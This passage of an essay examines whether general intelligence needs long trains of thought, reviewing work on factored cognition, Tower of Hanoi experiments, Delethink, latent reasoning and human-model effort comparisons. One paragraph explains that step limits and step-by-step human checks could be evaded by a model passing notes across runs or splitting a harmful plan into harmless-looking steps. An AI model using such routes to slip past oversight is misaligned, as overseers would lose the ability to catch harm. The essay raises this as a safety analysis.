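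Even if Metzinger's estimate is right, it concerns how often people control their thoughts, while the premise concerns what they are able to do. Someone who loses track of an argument twenty times in an afternoon can still finish it if she picks it up again each time. Metzinger could answer that until she notices a lapse, she lacks the ability to control her thoughts and isn't just failing to use it. But then the ability would come and go every few minutes, and we don't usually say that a pianist loses the ability to play whenever her attention drifts.

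People may also be able to control their thinking with less supervision than Metzinger suggests. The philosopher Zachary Irving argues in *Mind-wandering is unguided attention* (2016) that a person is guiding their attention if they would notice it straying and feel pulled back. A driver on a straight road controls the car without constantly correcting the steering, and someone absorbed in a proof may control their thinking in the same way. Hobbes similarly described a regulated train of thought as one in which the desired end keeps coming back to mind.

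Galen Strawson, a British philosopher, doubts that people direct their thoughts even when they are concentrating. His argument in *Mental Ballistics* (2003) is roughly this:

1. To choose to think a particular thought, a person would already need to have that thought in mind.
2. But then the person has already thought it, and there is nothing left to choose.
3. So nobody chooses the content of a new thought. It simply comes, or fails to come.

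Strawson allows that people do something when they set their minds to a problem and drag them back when they drift. After that they have to wait, and he compares the thinking that results to a missile that follows its own course after launch. Trying to remember a name is a familiar example.

Alfred Mele, an American philosopher, offers a useful reply. A person can set out to think of seven animals whose names begin with "g" and succeed. They didn't choose to think of "goat" before it occurred to them, but they intentionally brought about the result of thinking of seven suitable animals, and they had to reject any unsuitable ones that came to mind, such as "horse". A mathematician can choose the next step in a proof in a similar way. Several ideas occur to her without her choosing them, and she decides which to pursue.

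Strawson's argument is therefore a good objection to the idea that people select each thought before having it. But self-direction requires only some control over where the thinking goes next, and Strawson allows that people can return to the problem. Shallice and Burgess's patients found this so difficult when nothing in the street reminded them of what they had meant to do.

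## Whether a long train of thought can be split into short ones

A written list and an alarm clock might have helped Shallice and Burgess's patients a good deal. With enough outside help, a long train of thought may not need a single mind that can follow it. Many people, or many runs of a language model, could each do a little of the thinking and leave notes for the next. If such a team could do everything people expect of a general intelligence, even though no member could follow more than ten steps, it would look like a counterexample to the premise.

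### Notes and groups

Few people can multiply 347 by 86 in their heads, but most can do it on paper. The written method breaks the problem into products of single digits, and the page holds each result until the person needs it. *Building AGI One Word at a Time* (Smart and Clowes, 2026) describes the view that notebooks, diagrams and written words can literally be parts of a mind, and it puts a language model's chain of thought in the same category. On this view, general intelligence may come mainly from an ability to build such aids.

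People already split up their long trains of thought, and that matters more here than whether a notebook is part of a mind. A mathematician who spends a month on a proof sleeps every night, and on Monday she may need her notes to recover what she worked out on Friday. If she can pick up the argument from her notes, a colleague presumably could too, though he would miss anything she remembered but didn't write down.

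Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) that reasoning evolved for argument between people, not for solitary thought. People tend to look for reasons that support what they already believe, which makes them poor critics of their own arguments but good critics of other people's. Mercier and Sperber therefore expect people to reason better in groups, and one of their best examples is a puzzle called the Wason selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants pick the cards they need to turn over to check the rule that any card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The answer is A and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but many people choose A and 4.

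David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the task to students in 1998. Only 9% of those working alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. The groups did more than adopt the answer of a member who could solve it alone, because at a 9% success rate, a group of six has only a 43% chance of including such a person (1 − 0.91^6).

This is good evidence that other people can correct a faulty step. It is much weaker evidence about whether a long train of thought can be split, because the task takes only a few steps and everyone in the group hears the whole discussion.

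### Trees of brief consultations

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a much more thorough division of labour in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2016). A person has limited time to answer a hard question, but can pass smaller questions to copies of herself. If asked whether a city should build a bridge, she might ask one copy how much traffic it would carry and another what it would cost. Each copy can do the same, so the tree of questions can grow as large as the problem requires without anyone thinking for long.

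Christiano hoped that developers could train AI systems to give the answers such a tree would give. Human judgment could then guide a system on questions too hard for any one human. The plan depends on factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can divide hard thinking into small pieces.

The non-profit research organisation Ought tested part of this idea with human volunteers in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read a whole review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and each of those with short quotations. A second expert added quotations that might undermine the argument. Each judge saw only one step, such as a small claim and its quotations, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true. At least four people judged each step,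 and the method accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

Ought analysed 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims and 25 for false ones. Without any supporting argument, the judges were guessing. With the two-level arguments, which had about four steps each, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and one of the false ones. It was therefore right 69% of the time, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim.

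Even this modest success depended on the rules for combining judgments, which Ought chose after seeing the results. Two other reasonable choices gave 59% and 55%. The judges often disagreed widely about the same step. The experiment also could not show whether two levels of argument worked better than one.

Some of the failures came from the splitting itself. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotations, the characters were "rich kids" and "brats", which seemed to fit. The whole review made clear that they were older, because one was a college graduate, but the clues were too scattered to fit easily into a short quotation. In another case, the smaller claims supported only the conclusion that a reviewer was glad a film had spread despite a ban in China. The main claim was that he was glad its *political statement* had spread, and the judges overlooked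 the difference.

Ought wanted to try deeper trees and longer texts, but later turned to building Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models. This change is only weak evidence that the approach had failed, because an organisation can have many reasons to build something else. But an experiment with four-step arguments is also little evidence that people can divide a four-hundred-step argument this way. In every case, an expert who had read the whole review decided how to divide the argument.

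### The Tower of Hanoi

Language models make larger experiments possible because nobody has to recruit a volunteer for each step. Many of these experiments use the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first peg. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

To move n disks, the player moves the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the third peg, and then the smaller disks on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks need 2^n − 1 moves. Three disks need 7 moves, ten need 1,023 and twenty need 1,048,575.

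#### The collapse and the replies

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models from early 2025 on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles, with 25 attempts per model at each size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks but almost never with eight or more. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Including the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had trouble carrying out exact steps, even when they didn't have to work out the method themselves.

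Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that much of the collapse came from the design of the tests. A list of moves for 13 disks would exceed the 64,000 tokens the models could write, and some models had stopped early, writing that they did so to avoid a very long answer. Another puzzle, about ferrying people across a river, was impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the models scored zero for not solving it. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, though he ran few trials.

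Lawsen wrote most of the reply with the language model Claude Opus. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him as saying that he had intended it as obvious satire. Still, the impossible puzzle was a real mistake. The point about output limits is less convincing because, as Lawsen concedes, most models failed before nine disks, when they still had plenty of room. A tendency to keep answers short also doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first wrong move around move 100 with ten disks but before move 50 with twelve. The programs show that the models could specify the method, but an ordinary computer would carry out the 32,767 moves.

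A small, constant error rate can explain much of the collapse, even if the model reasons no worse as the puzzle grows. A model that gets 99% of moves right has a 73% chance of making 31 correct moves in a row, an 8% chance of making 255, and almost no chance of making 1,023. These results are also too old to be good evidence about the models of late 2026. They matter here mainly because they led other researchers to try splitting the puzzle up.

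#### A million steps

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks by giving every move to a separate call to a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each call received only the general method, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the new position, both of which went to the next call. According to *LEAD* (2026), which also tests this approach, discarding the history prevents errors from building up in the model's input. A wrong position would still carry over into every later call, so the system also needed a way to catch mistakes.

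Meyerson and colleagues used voting. For each move, they kept sampling answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. If a call is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong answer that it might give instead, the probability that the right answer gets k votes ahead first is

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

Suppose each call is wrong once in a thousand times. Without voting, the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is about 1 in 10^456. If the winning answer must lead by three votes, the chance of a mistake on a given move falls to about one in a billion, and the chance of a perfect solution rises to 99.9%. The lead needed grows slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of moves.

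The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If a particular position makes the model err every time, more votes will not help. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. One move still took 18 rounds of voting, but the system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

This shows that a system can follow a very long procedure reliably even if each call does only one step. It doesn't show that the system can solve problems of great serial depth, because the Tower of Hanoi doesn't have great serial depth. Anyone can work out a move from its number alone. The moving disk's rank, counting from the smallest, is one more than the number of times the move's number can be halved without a remainder. Move 12 can be halved twice, to 6 and then 3, so it moves the third-smallest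 disk. A similar rule gives the destination, so a million people could write down the whole solution at once, each working out one move.

The system also had very little self-direction. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the method and decided what counted as a step, and an ordinary program passed each position to the next call. They distinguish executing a plan from insight, which includes finding the plan, and they tested only execution.

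### Passing on a few pages

Most hard problems don't come with a description as compact as the position of 20 disks. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, let a model decide for itself what the next stretch of reasoning would need. In their method, Delethink, the model reasons for about 8,000 tokens. The program then deletes everything except the question, the first hundred or so tokens and the last 4,000, and the model continues from there. In five stretches, it can write 24,000 tokens without reading more than about 8,000 at a time. A process is "Markovian" if what happens next depends only on its present state.

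Aghajohari and colleagues trained a small reasoning model in this way, using reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. The model had to learn to write down, near the end of each stretch, whatever it would need later. It did at least as well as one they trained to write 24,000 tokens in a single chain with nothing deleted. A model limited to 8,000 tokens in total scored 5.5% lower. So the extra reasoning helped, but the model did not need to have access to all of it at once.

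The model could also continue for much longer than it had in training. Some problems took it up to 140,000 tokens to solve, about 17 times as many as it could process at once. This is a much better example than the Tower of Hanoi of a long, self-directed train of thought split into short pieces, because the model chose the steps, wrote the notes and decided when it had finished, although the program set where each piece ended.

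The notes still have to be large enough. Accuracy was clearly lower when each stretch was only 2,000 tokens long. Aghajohari and colleagues also gave crosswords to larger models that had no special training. A crossword solver has to remember every word already in the grid. The models remained competitive, but deleting old text sometimes deleted answers they had found. A model can avoid some of this by summarising its reasoning instead of keeping the last few pages, as in InftyThink, which *InftyThink+* (2026) compares with Delethink. Summaries can lose important details too. Software that runs language models on long tasks has to deal with the same problem.

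### One long chain against many short ones

In Delethink, each stretch of reasoning depends on the one before it. The case against the premise would be stronger if short pieces of thinking worked just as well in parallel, with no notes passed between them.

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, studied a task where a long train of thought cannot be split into short ones. The model receives a jumbled list of links between numbered points and must identify which of two destinations is connected to a starting point. In the simplest version, the links form two separate paths. Mirtaheri and colleagues analyse a simplified reasoner that looks up one point's neighbours at a time. If each path has 100 links, 99 lookups are enough to find the answer, but a reasoner with 49 or fewer does no better than guessing. In tests on reasoning models, a majority vote among many chains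 of thought didn't help if the chains were too short.

They also trained small transformers on networks with detours and dead ends. Some learned to explore and go back after a wrong turn, while others learned from examples of the shortest route. On the largest networks, with five sections, the explorers always succeeded and the others never did. The second group could not identify the right turning, so their success rate was about the same as guessing at every junction. For d sections, guessing succeeds once in 3 × 4^(d−1) attempts, which is once in 768 for five sections and once in about 790,000 for ten. Many short attempts can make up for one long one, but the number required soon becomes impractical as sections are added.

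More reasoning isn't always better, though. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several chains of thought that a model wrote for the same question. The shortest chain was right more often than a random one, by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points on mathematics tests, and the longest was right less often. But the models determined when each chain ended, and a chain may be long because the reasoning has gone off course. The result is a good reason not to treat length as a measure of quality, but it doesn't show that the models could have solved the problems with chains of any chosen length.

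Mirtaheri and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks like the ones they tested. On those tasks, they found that once each chain is long enough, parallel attempts become a better use of computing power than longer chains. Their short chains also could not share results with each other. If each reasoner instead left the next one a note such as "the path has reached point 57", a hundred reasoners could follow a path of a hundred links, one link each. So the results support the claim that some problems need many dependent steps, but not the claim that one reasoner has to take them all.

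### Who divides the problem

Somebody still has to decide how to divide the thinking. The researchers did this in the Tower of Hanoi experiment, an expert who had read the whole review did it in Ought's, and the experimenter did it in Duncan's matrix problems. If choosing a good division takes a long train of thought, splitting only moves the difficult thinking to an earlier stage.

A long train of thought can probably be split into short ones for some problems. Once a mathematician knows which intermediate results will lead to the conclusion, she can give each part of the proof to a different colleague. But finding those results is often most of the work, and she may spend weeks trying to prove one part before discovering that the division was bad.

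Christiano answers that people can split up the job of dividing, too. Each person divides only the question in front of them, so nobody has to plan the whole tree. If a division fails, one person can report it and another can try a different division. Meyerson and colleagues ran a preliminary version of this, in which some model calls divided a problem in two and others voted on the proposed divisions. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers. But schoolchildren learn how to divide up a multiplication, and the models had no doubt read many descriptions of the method. The important test would be a problem that nobody knows how to divide. Meyerson and colleagues ask whether some important problems have no suitable division, or none that anyone could feasibly find.

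A series of small decisions about how to divide a problem can itself be a long train of thought. If each division depends on why the previous one failed, the decisions have to be made one after another. Sharing them among many people makes each person's job easier but doesn't shorten the sequence.

### The part and the whole

Splitting refutes only the version of the premise that requires a single person or a single run of a model to hold an entire train of thought. Delethink is good evidence against that version, and so is every mathematician who relies on notes. When splitting worked on a long task, the long train of thought still took place, and the system as a whole was able to follow it. Likewise, a person can follow a proof even though no single neuron can. A counterexample to the premise itself would have to be a generally intelligent team that could not follow a long train of thought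 however its members were arranged, and none of these experiments describes one.

This defence, like the one for a system that leaves its long calculations to a computer, is too easy unless there is a limit on what counts as part of the system. It seems reasonable to count a notebook, which only stores what the thinker has written, but not a tutor who supplies every next question. By that standard, the model in Delethink directed its own long train of thought with the help of storage. The calls to GPT-4.1 mini were more like a tutored pupil, because people had supplied the method in advance.

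The difference also matters for safety. If a model can pass notes to its next run, limiting how long it can reason in one run does not limit the system's train of thought, so the step counter that Melo and colleagues propose would have to count steps across all the runs. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that tiny steps could make AI safer, because people can check each one and restrict the information and actions available to each call. That is plausible when people have written the plan. If the system writes its own plan, each step could look harmless even if the whole sequence is harmful, and a person checking the steps one at a time could miss the harm, much as Ought's judges missed the gap in the argument about the banned film.

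## Language models with and without intermediate steps

Psychologists can hurry people through a problem but cannot be sure how much thinking people still do. Language models allow a cleaner experiment, because the same network can either answer immediately or write thousands of tokens of reasoning first. If general intelligence requires an extended train of thought, a model that has to answer immediately should lose much of whatever general intelligence it has.

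Even a model that answers at once takes a few steps, one for each layer of its network. Some networks can take extra steps without writing anything, by running the same layers again or by feeding their internal state back in. The three conditions to compare are therefore answering at once, taking extra hidden steps, and writing steps out.

### One small network, three conditions

*Beyond Memorization* (2025) compares all three using cellular automata like Rule 110, but with rows of 20 cells and rules that use two neighbours on each side. A network sees the row at ten successive ticks and must work out the rule and predict the row one to four ticks later. There are about 4.3 billion possible rules, and none of those in the test appeared in training, so the network cannot succeed by memorising them.

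A transformer with four layers that answered at once predicted the next row with 95% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 40% for two ticks ahead and to below 25% for three or four. Extra steps let the network predict further ahead:

| Condition | How far ahead the network could predict |
|---|---|
| Answering at once | One tick |
| Hidden steps (the network can rerun its layers) | Two ticks, with some success |
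| Written steps, with a reward only for the final answer | Three ticks |
| Written steps, after training on correct examples of them | Four ticks, the most that the researchers tried |

Adding layers also helped, but predictions four ticks ahead remained poor even with 16 layers. Making the layers wider made little difference.

Writing out steps gives a network more computation and also lets it take the steps in order, so it is hard to tell which of these helps. One experiment comes close to separating them. The researchers trained the network to predict all the coming rows at once. It learned from the same intermediate rows and had a similar amount of computation available, but it could not read each row before predicting the next. This training did not help by itself, so most of the benefit of written steps probably came from taking them in order.

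The experiment does not show that four ticks are too many for a single pass. A cell's state after four ticks depends on only 17 cells, and a fairly shallow circuit could apply a known rule four times. The 16-layer network may have been deep enough to do this but failed to learn the right method. Written steps can therefore make a method easier to learn even if they aren't needed to carry it out. Four steps are also far fewer than an extended train of thought would involve.

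The researchers gave large language models a version of the task in words, in which friends around a table raise or lower their hands according to a hidden rule. With seven friends, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct about 72% of the time when predicting the next round and 69% when predicting four rounds ahead. Accuracy hardly fell, so the hard part for this model was probably finding the rule, not applying it repeatedly. Both scores are probably too low, because the program that extracted the answers often misread them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, did only slightly better with a large budget for reasoning than with none. Both models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

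### What reasoning models gained

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) recalls that in mid-2023 his colleagues first saw results that made them confident they could scale up the training of reasoning models. The training drew out an ability to form chains of thought in models that had already learned to predict text. He writes that much of what OpenAI's models can do now comes from reasoning in words. He is in a good position to know, but his essay gives no measurements.

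DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published some in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its reasoning model, R1, and its ordinary chat model, V3, began as the same network and differ in their later training. They scored as follows:

| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 88.5% | 90.8% |
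| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 24.9% | 30.1% |

R1 eliminated about two-thirds of V3's errors on the mathematics competition but only about a fifth on MMLU. It also improved little on SimpleQA, as expected, since a model usually cannot work out a fact it never learned.

V3 also writes out some working when it answers a mathematics problem, so this comparison is not quite between steps and no steps. R1's extra training may also have improved more than the length of its reasoning. DeepSeek's experiment with another model, R1-Zero, is more informative. The company took the same starting network and rewarded it for correct final answers and for using the right format, without giving it any examples of reasoning. Its score on the mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. During training its chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, apparently because longer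 reasoning led to more rewards.

There is some evidence that reasoning also brings gains outside mathematics and science. *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning* compares ten models on eight sets of medical questions. R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, another reasoning model, often gave the best accuracy for their cost. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* tests whether presentation, such as preselecting an option, affects a model's choices. More reasoning made the strongest models less sensitive to such nudges, but in one setting GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at the low reasoning level as at the minimum level.

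### Where written steps add little

Before reasoning models, people got chains of thought by asking ordinary models to think step by step. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 results from 110 papers that compared this method with asking for the answer directly. Written steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbol manipulation, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, models averaged 56.8% with written steps and 56.1% without.

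Their own experiments, with 14 models and 20 sets of questions, gave similar results. On MMLU, up to 95% of the improvement from written steps came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Written steps made almost no difference on common-sense questions, such as where on a river someone could hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. The answer is a waterfall, which neither people nor models seem to reach by a long argument.

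Sprague and colleagues also separated writing a formal plan for a mathematical or logical problem from carrying it out. Written steps helped the model mostly with carrying out the plan, and a conventional program that solves equations or logic problems did that part better than the model did.

These results count against the idea that models need written steps for most tasks that call for intelligence. They are weaker evidence against the premise, because nearly all the questions were short, and a model has little to gain from writing out twenty steps when a question takes one or two. Organising a long legal case might take many dependent steps even though it involves no equations, and none of these tests includes a task like this. The later results for R1 show that training a model to reason can help on difficult science questions as well as competition mathematics.

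Perhaps the best evidence against the premise is how much language models could do before they could reason at length. In *Language and Thought*, a chapter written in 2024, Rothschild argues that models such as GPT-4 already drew sensible conclusions about many subjects by combining what they knew about people, places, causes and numbers, but acknowledges that they were poor at careful logic and at keeping track of long arguments. If Rothschild is right on both points, the ability to reason about many subjects is largely separable from the ability to reason at length. GPT-4 is a counterexample to the premise only if it was generally intelligent. Rothschild does not claim that it was, and it scored only 27% under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. It is better described as evidence that a system can get surprisingly far towards general intelligence without much capacity for extended thought.

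Models sometimes do worse on a task when they think for longer. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues tested models on tasks that psychologists had found people do worse when they put their reasoning into words. In one task, the model sees strings of letters that follow a hidden set of rules, then judges whether new strings follow them too. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored up to 36.3 percentage points lower than GPT-4o, which answered directly. A pattern may be easier to recognise than to state, and a model that tries to state it may settle on the wrong rule.

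This does not count against having the capacity for extended thought, since a thinker with that capacity can choose not to use it. It does suggest that a general intelligence needs some way to tell when a problem is worth thinking about, which is part of self-direction.

Pachocki reports that as OpenAI has improved the first stage of training, in which models learn to predict text, its models have become much smarter "without using verbalized reasoning at all". Some problems that once needed a written chain of thought may therefore no longer need one. But reasoning models have improved at the same time, so this doesn't show that written steps are becoming unnecessary for the hardest problems a model can solve.

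### Long training in place of long thought

Chess seems to require thinking ahead, and most strong chess programs search through enormous numbers of possible continuations before each move. Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to do without this search in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024). They used Stockfish, a conventional program, to evaluate the available moves in positions from 10 million games, and trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the resulting 15 billion or so evaluations. The network plays by scoring every legal move and choosing the one with the best score, without searching any further ahead.

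The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, a higher rating than nearly all human players have. It also solved difficult chess puzzles. It cannot have memorised the answers, because chess games soon reach positions that nobody has played before. Unlike the human experts Dreyfus described, this network never went through a stage of following rules or deliberating.

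However, it learned its skill from Stockfish, a program that does search. Stockfish carried out billions of calculations, and training compressed the results into a network that can respond immediately. Liu and colleagues allowed for this possibility, that a long process of learning might produce a system that acts quickly.

The network may also look a few moves ahead within a single pass. In the online dialogue *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, habryka and dxu discuss AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other games by playing against itself. Its network learned to imitate the results of a search, so dxu suspected that it internally did something like looking past the next move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues later reported signs of this in a similar chess network. In selected positions,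 they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal state with 92% accuracy. So even a network that plays chess without search may follow a short train of thought. But dxu points out that adding a real search still improves play after the network itself has stopped improving.

Training can compress written reasoning in much the same way. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber first trained a small model, GPT-2, to multiply numbers by writing out the working. They then removed the working in stages as training continued, until the model had to give the answer without any. It could then multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. Models trained only on questions and answers failed on numbers longer than four digits.

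But multiplication has little serial depth, because it amounts to adding up a list of numbers. The written method took many steps because people and small models find it easier that way. Deng and colleagues' result therefore shows that a long written chain is sometimes convenient but unnecessary. It gives no reason to think that training could compress a chain of 100,000 logic gates into a few dozen layers.

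Chess is also a single game with fixed rules, for which Stockfish could supply billions of correct answers. A general intelligence has to deal with problems that nobody has solved, so there are no existing answers to compress. It would have to generalise from the problems in its training, as the chess network does from one position to another, but over a far wider range. Nobody has shown whether this is possible.

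### Steps that nobody writes down

A written chain of thought forces a model to turn its internal state, which consists of thousands of numbers, into a single token before each new step. Some researchers have tried to avoid this bottleneck with latent reasoning, in which the intermediate results stay inside the network as numbers. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Shibo Hao and colleagues took GPT-2's final internal state after each pass and fed it back in directly, in place of the next word. After a few such steps, the model answered in words. They tested this on school mathematics problems and on made-up logic problems in which the model has to find a path through a network of categories:

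| Problems | Answering at once | Hidden steps | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 16.5% | 34.1% | 42.9% |
| Paths through categories | 76.7% | 97.0% | 77.5% |

Hidden steps did much better than answering at once on both, and better than written steps on the path problems. Hao and colleagues think that an internal state can keep several possible paths open, while a written step commits the model to one. However, a model that had learned to drop its written steps by Deng's method scored 98.2% on the path problems with neither written nor hidden steps. A single pass was therefore enough for the path problems, and the benefit of hidden steps there may have come mostly from a better training method.

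Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a larger model, with 3.5 billion parameters, that can repeat one block of its layers as many times as the user chooses before producing each token. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), they report that more repetitions improved its scores on reasoning tests, sometimes dramatically. At the highest settings, it did as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters.

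Latent reasoning is evidence about what form a train of thought can take, but not about whether intelligence needs one. Each pass through Geiping's block uses the result of the previous pass, so it counts as a step in a train of thought unless the definition requires words. If hidden steps turn out to work as well as written ones, people will be able to read less of the reasoning, but the claim that general intelligence requires an extended train of thought will be no weaker.

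The intermediate steps can also be pictures. *Chain of Time* (2025) asks image generators to predict where a moving object will be up to ten seconds later. With a swinging pendulum, Google's Nano Banana Pro had an average error of 420 when it drew the final picture directly, 337 when it first drew the halfway point, and 232 when it drew each quarter of the way in turn.

Rothschild thinks words have a special advantage because they leave out nearly everything irrelevant. He points out that all of *War and Peace* takes up about as much computer memory as 30 seconds of poor-quality video. He thinks this compression makes it feasible to reason about anything, and he believes the arrival of reasoning models supports his view. The argument is plausible as an account of how models *learn* to reason, since every model in these comparisons of latent reasoning had first learned from text. But it does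 not follow that models have to keep using words once they have learned, just as the men with severe aphasia did not need grammar to do arithmetic.

#### Computation without order

Experiments with written steps can mislead because extra tokens provide more computation even if the steps don't build on one another. Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman showed this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) by training small transformers on problems such as checking whether any three items in a list add up to zero. The transformers could not solve the longer problems when they answered immediately, but they could when they first produced a row of meaningless dots.

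The dots contain no intermediate results. Since they are fixed in advance, the model can process them all at the same time, so they allow more parallel computation but don't add sequential steps. They helped here because the task involved checking many combinations, and no check depended on the result of another. So a problem may not need a train of thought even if a model does better on it by writing out steps. A fair test, according to Sprague and colleagues, would give the model that answers directly an equal amount of computation, perhaps by combining its answers to several versions of the question, but few comparisons do this.

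The written text may also not show the reasoning that produced the answer. Andrea de Varda, a neuroscientist at MIT, says in MIT News' *The cost of thinking* that chains of thought often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right. He infers that the real computation probably happens in an abstract form inside the network. If so, a thousand tokens could correspond to far fewer than a thousand useful steps, or to steps quite different from those written.

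### Human thinking time

If people and language models need more steps for the same problems, the reason may lie in the problems rather than in some peculiarity of the human brain. That would help to extend findings about people to machines. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues tested whether the same problems take both more steps. They timed people on seven kinds of problem and counted the tokens that reasoning models wrote before answering the same ones.

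*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found that the problems that took people longest also tended to produce the longest chains of thought in models. The correlations within each kind of problem ranged from 0.34 to 0.89. The correlation between the averages for each kind was 0.97, though there were only seven kinds. Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and puzzles that require finding the rule that turns one coloured grid into another took the most.

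*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) describes three published objections. Ivan Vankov and colleagues found that changing a model's reasoning effort setting barely affected its accuracy on five of six tasks, and that the model wrote at length even about 2 + 2. They suspected that models had simply learned to be wordy. Yueqing Hu argued that the text might help a model produce its answer without recording the computation behind it. Marin Dujmović compared a bird with a car to argue that two systems can behave similarly but work differently. De Varda and colleagues replied that they had claimed only a similarity in behaviour.

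Dujmović's objection barely weakens the argument here, because the premise is about how many steps a problem needs, whatever mechanism carries them out. Vankov's objection is more serious, because if models write more about some problems only because those problems look hard, the length of the text is poor evidence that the problems need more steps.

Hu and Wang tested this by running two of OpenAI's models at low, medium and high effort. The match with human times was almost the same at every setting. They conclude that training fixes how a model divides its effort between problems, but the experiment provides little support for this because on arithmetic the setting barely changed how much the models wrote. Hu and Wang acknowledge that they can't test whether length matters with a setting that doesn't change it.

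Their comparison of different sums is better evidence. The models nearly always wrote more when a sum had more numbers, more digits, a subtraction or a digit to carry. Carrying clearly slowed people down when the sum was in digits but not when it was in words, and the larger model showed a similar difference. General wordiness does not easily explain that. Hu and Wang also cite an earlier study of models that learned to reason by imitating another model's chains of thought. These models still wrote long chains, but their average correlation with human times was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated.

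A model might still learn which forms of problem are hard and write more when it sees them. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, therefore used problems whose form gives no clue to their difficulty. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The solver has to choose between two explanations, that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone rang during a performance. The second is correct. Arthur gave 160 of these problems to 120 people and seven reasoning models.

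After Arthur allowed for the length of each problem, the correlations between human times and the length of the models' reasoning ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. Models and people also tended to get the same problems wrong. But DeepSeek's V3, which is not a reasoning model, had a correlation of 0.20 when he asked it to think step by step. The difference between that and R1's 0.33 could easily be due to chance, so the match doesn't clearly depend on training a model to reason. The trains of thought were also very short. People took about nine minutes to get through 40 problems, less than 14 seconds each, so their times are weak evidence about problems that take an afternoon.

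People and models differ more in how they behave when they fail. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed de Varda's data on the coloured grids and compared attempts at the same puzzle. People spent about 27% longer on successful attempts than on failed ones, and changed more squares. Many of their failed attempts were short, as if they had given up. Reasoning models produced longer chains of thought when they failed, and these contained more words such as "wait" and "actually" than successful attempts of the same length.

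Wang suggests that people tend to continue when more work seems likely to help, whereas a model may keep writing after its reasoning has stopped making progress. But each model attempted each puzzle only once, so Wang had to compare one model's success with another's failure. The pattern was also less clear on problems about relations, such as working out who is taller than whom. When he analysed people and models separately, successful attempts at these problems were longer in both groups. Running one model many times on the same puzzle would better test whether it can detect when it is stuck.

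## How well AI systems keep long reasoning on course

Reasoning models often write more when they fail than when they succeed, so a long chain of thought isn't necessarily a sign of progress. To follow an extended train of thought unaided, a system has to avoid or correct mistakes and notice when to change direction or stop. According to one well-known argument, language models can't do this for long because their errors compound.

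### Compounding errors

Suppose a system gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance that all n steps are right is p^n. A system that gets 99% of its steps right has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake and almost no chance of completing 1,000. If it gets 99.9% right, its chances are 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

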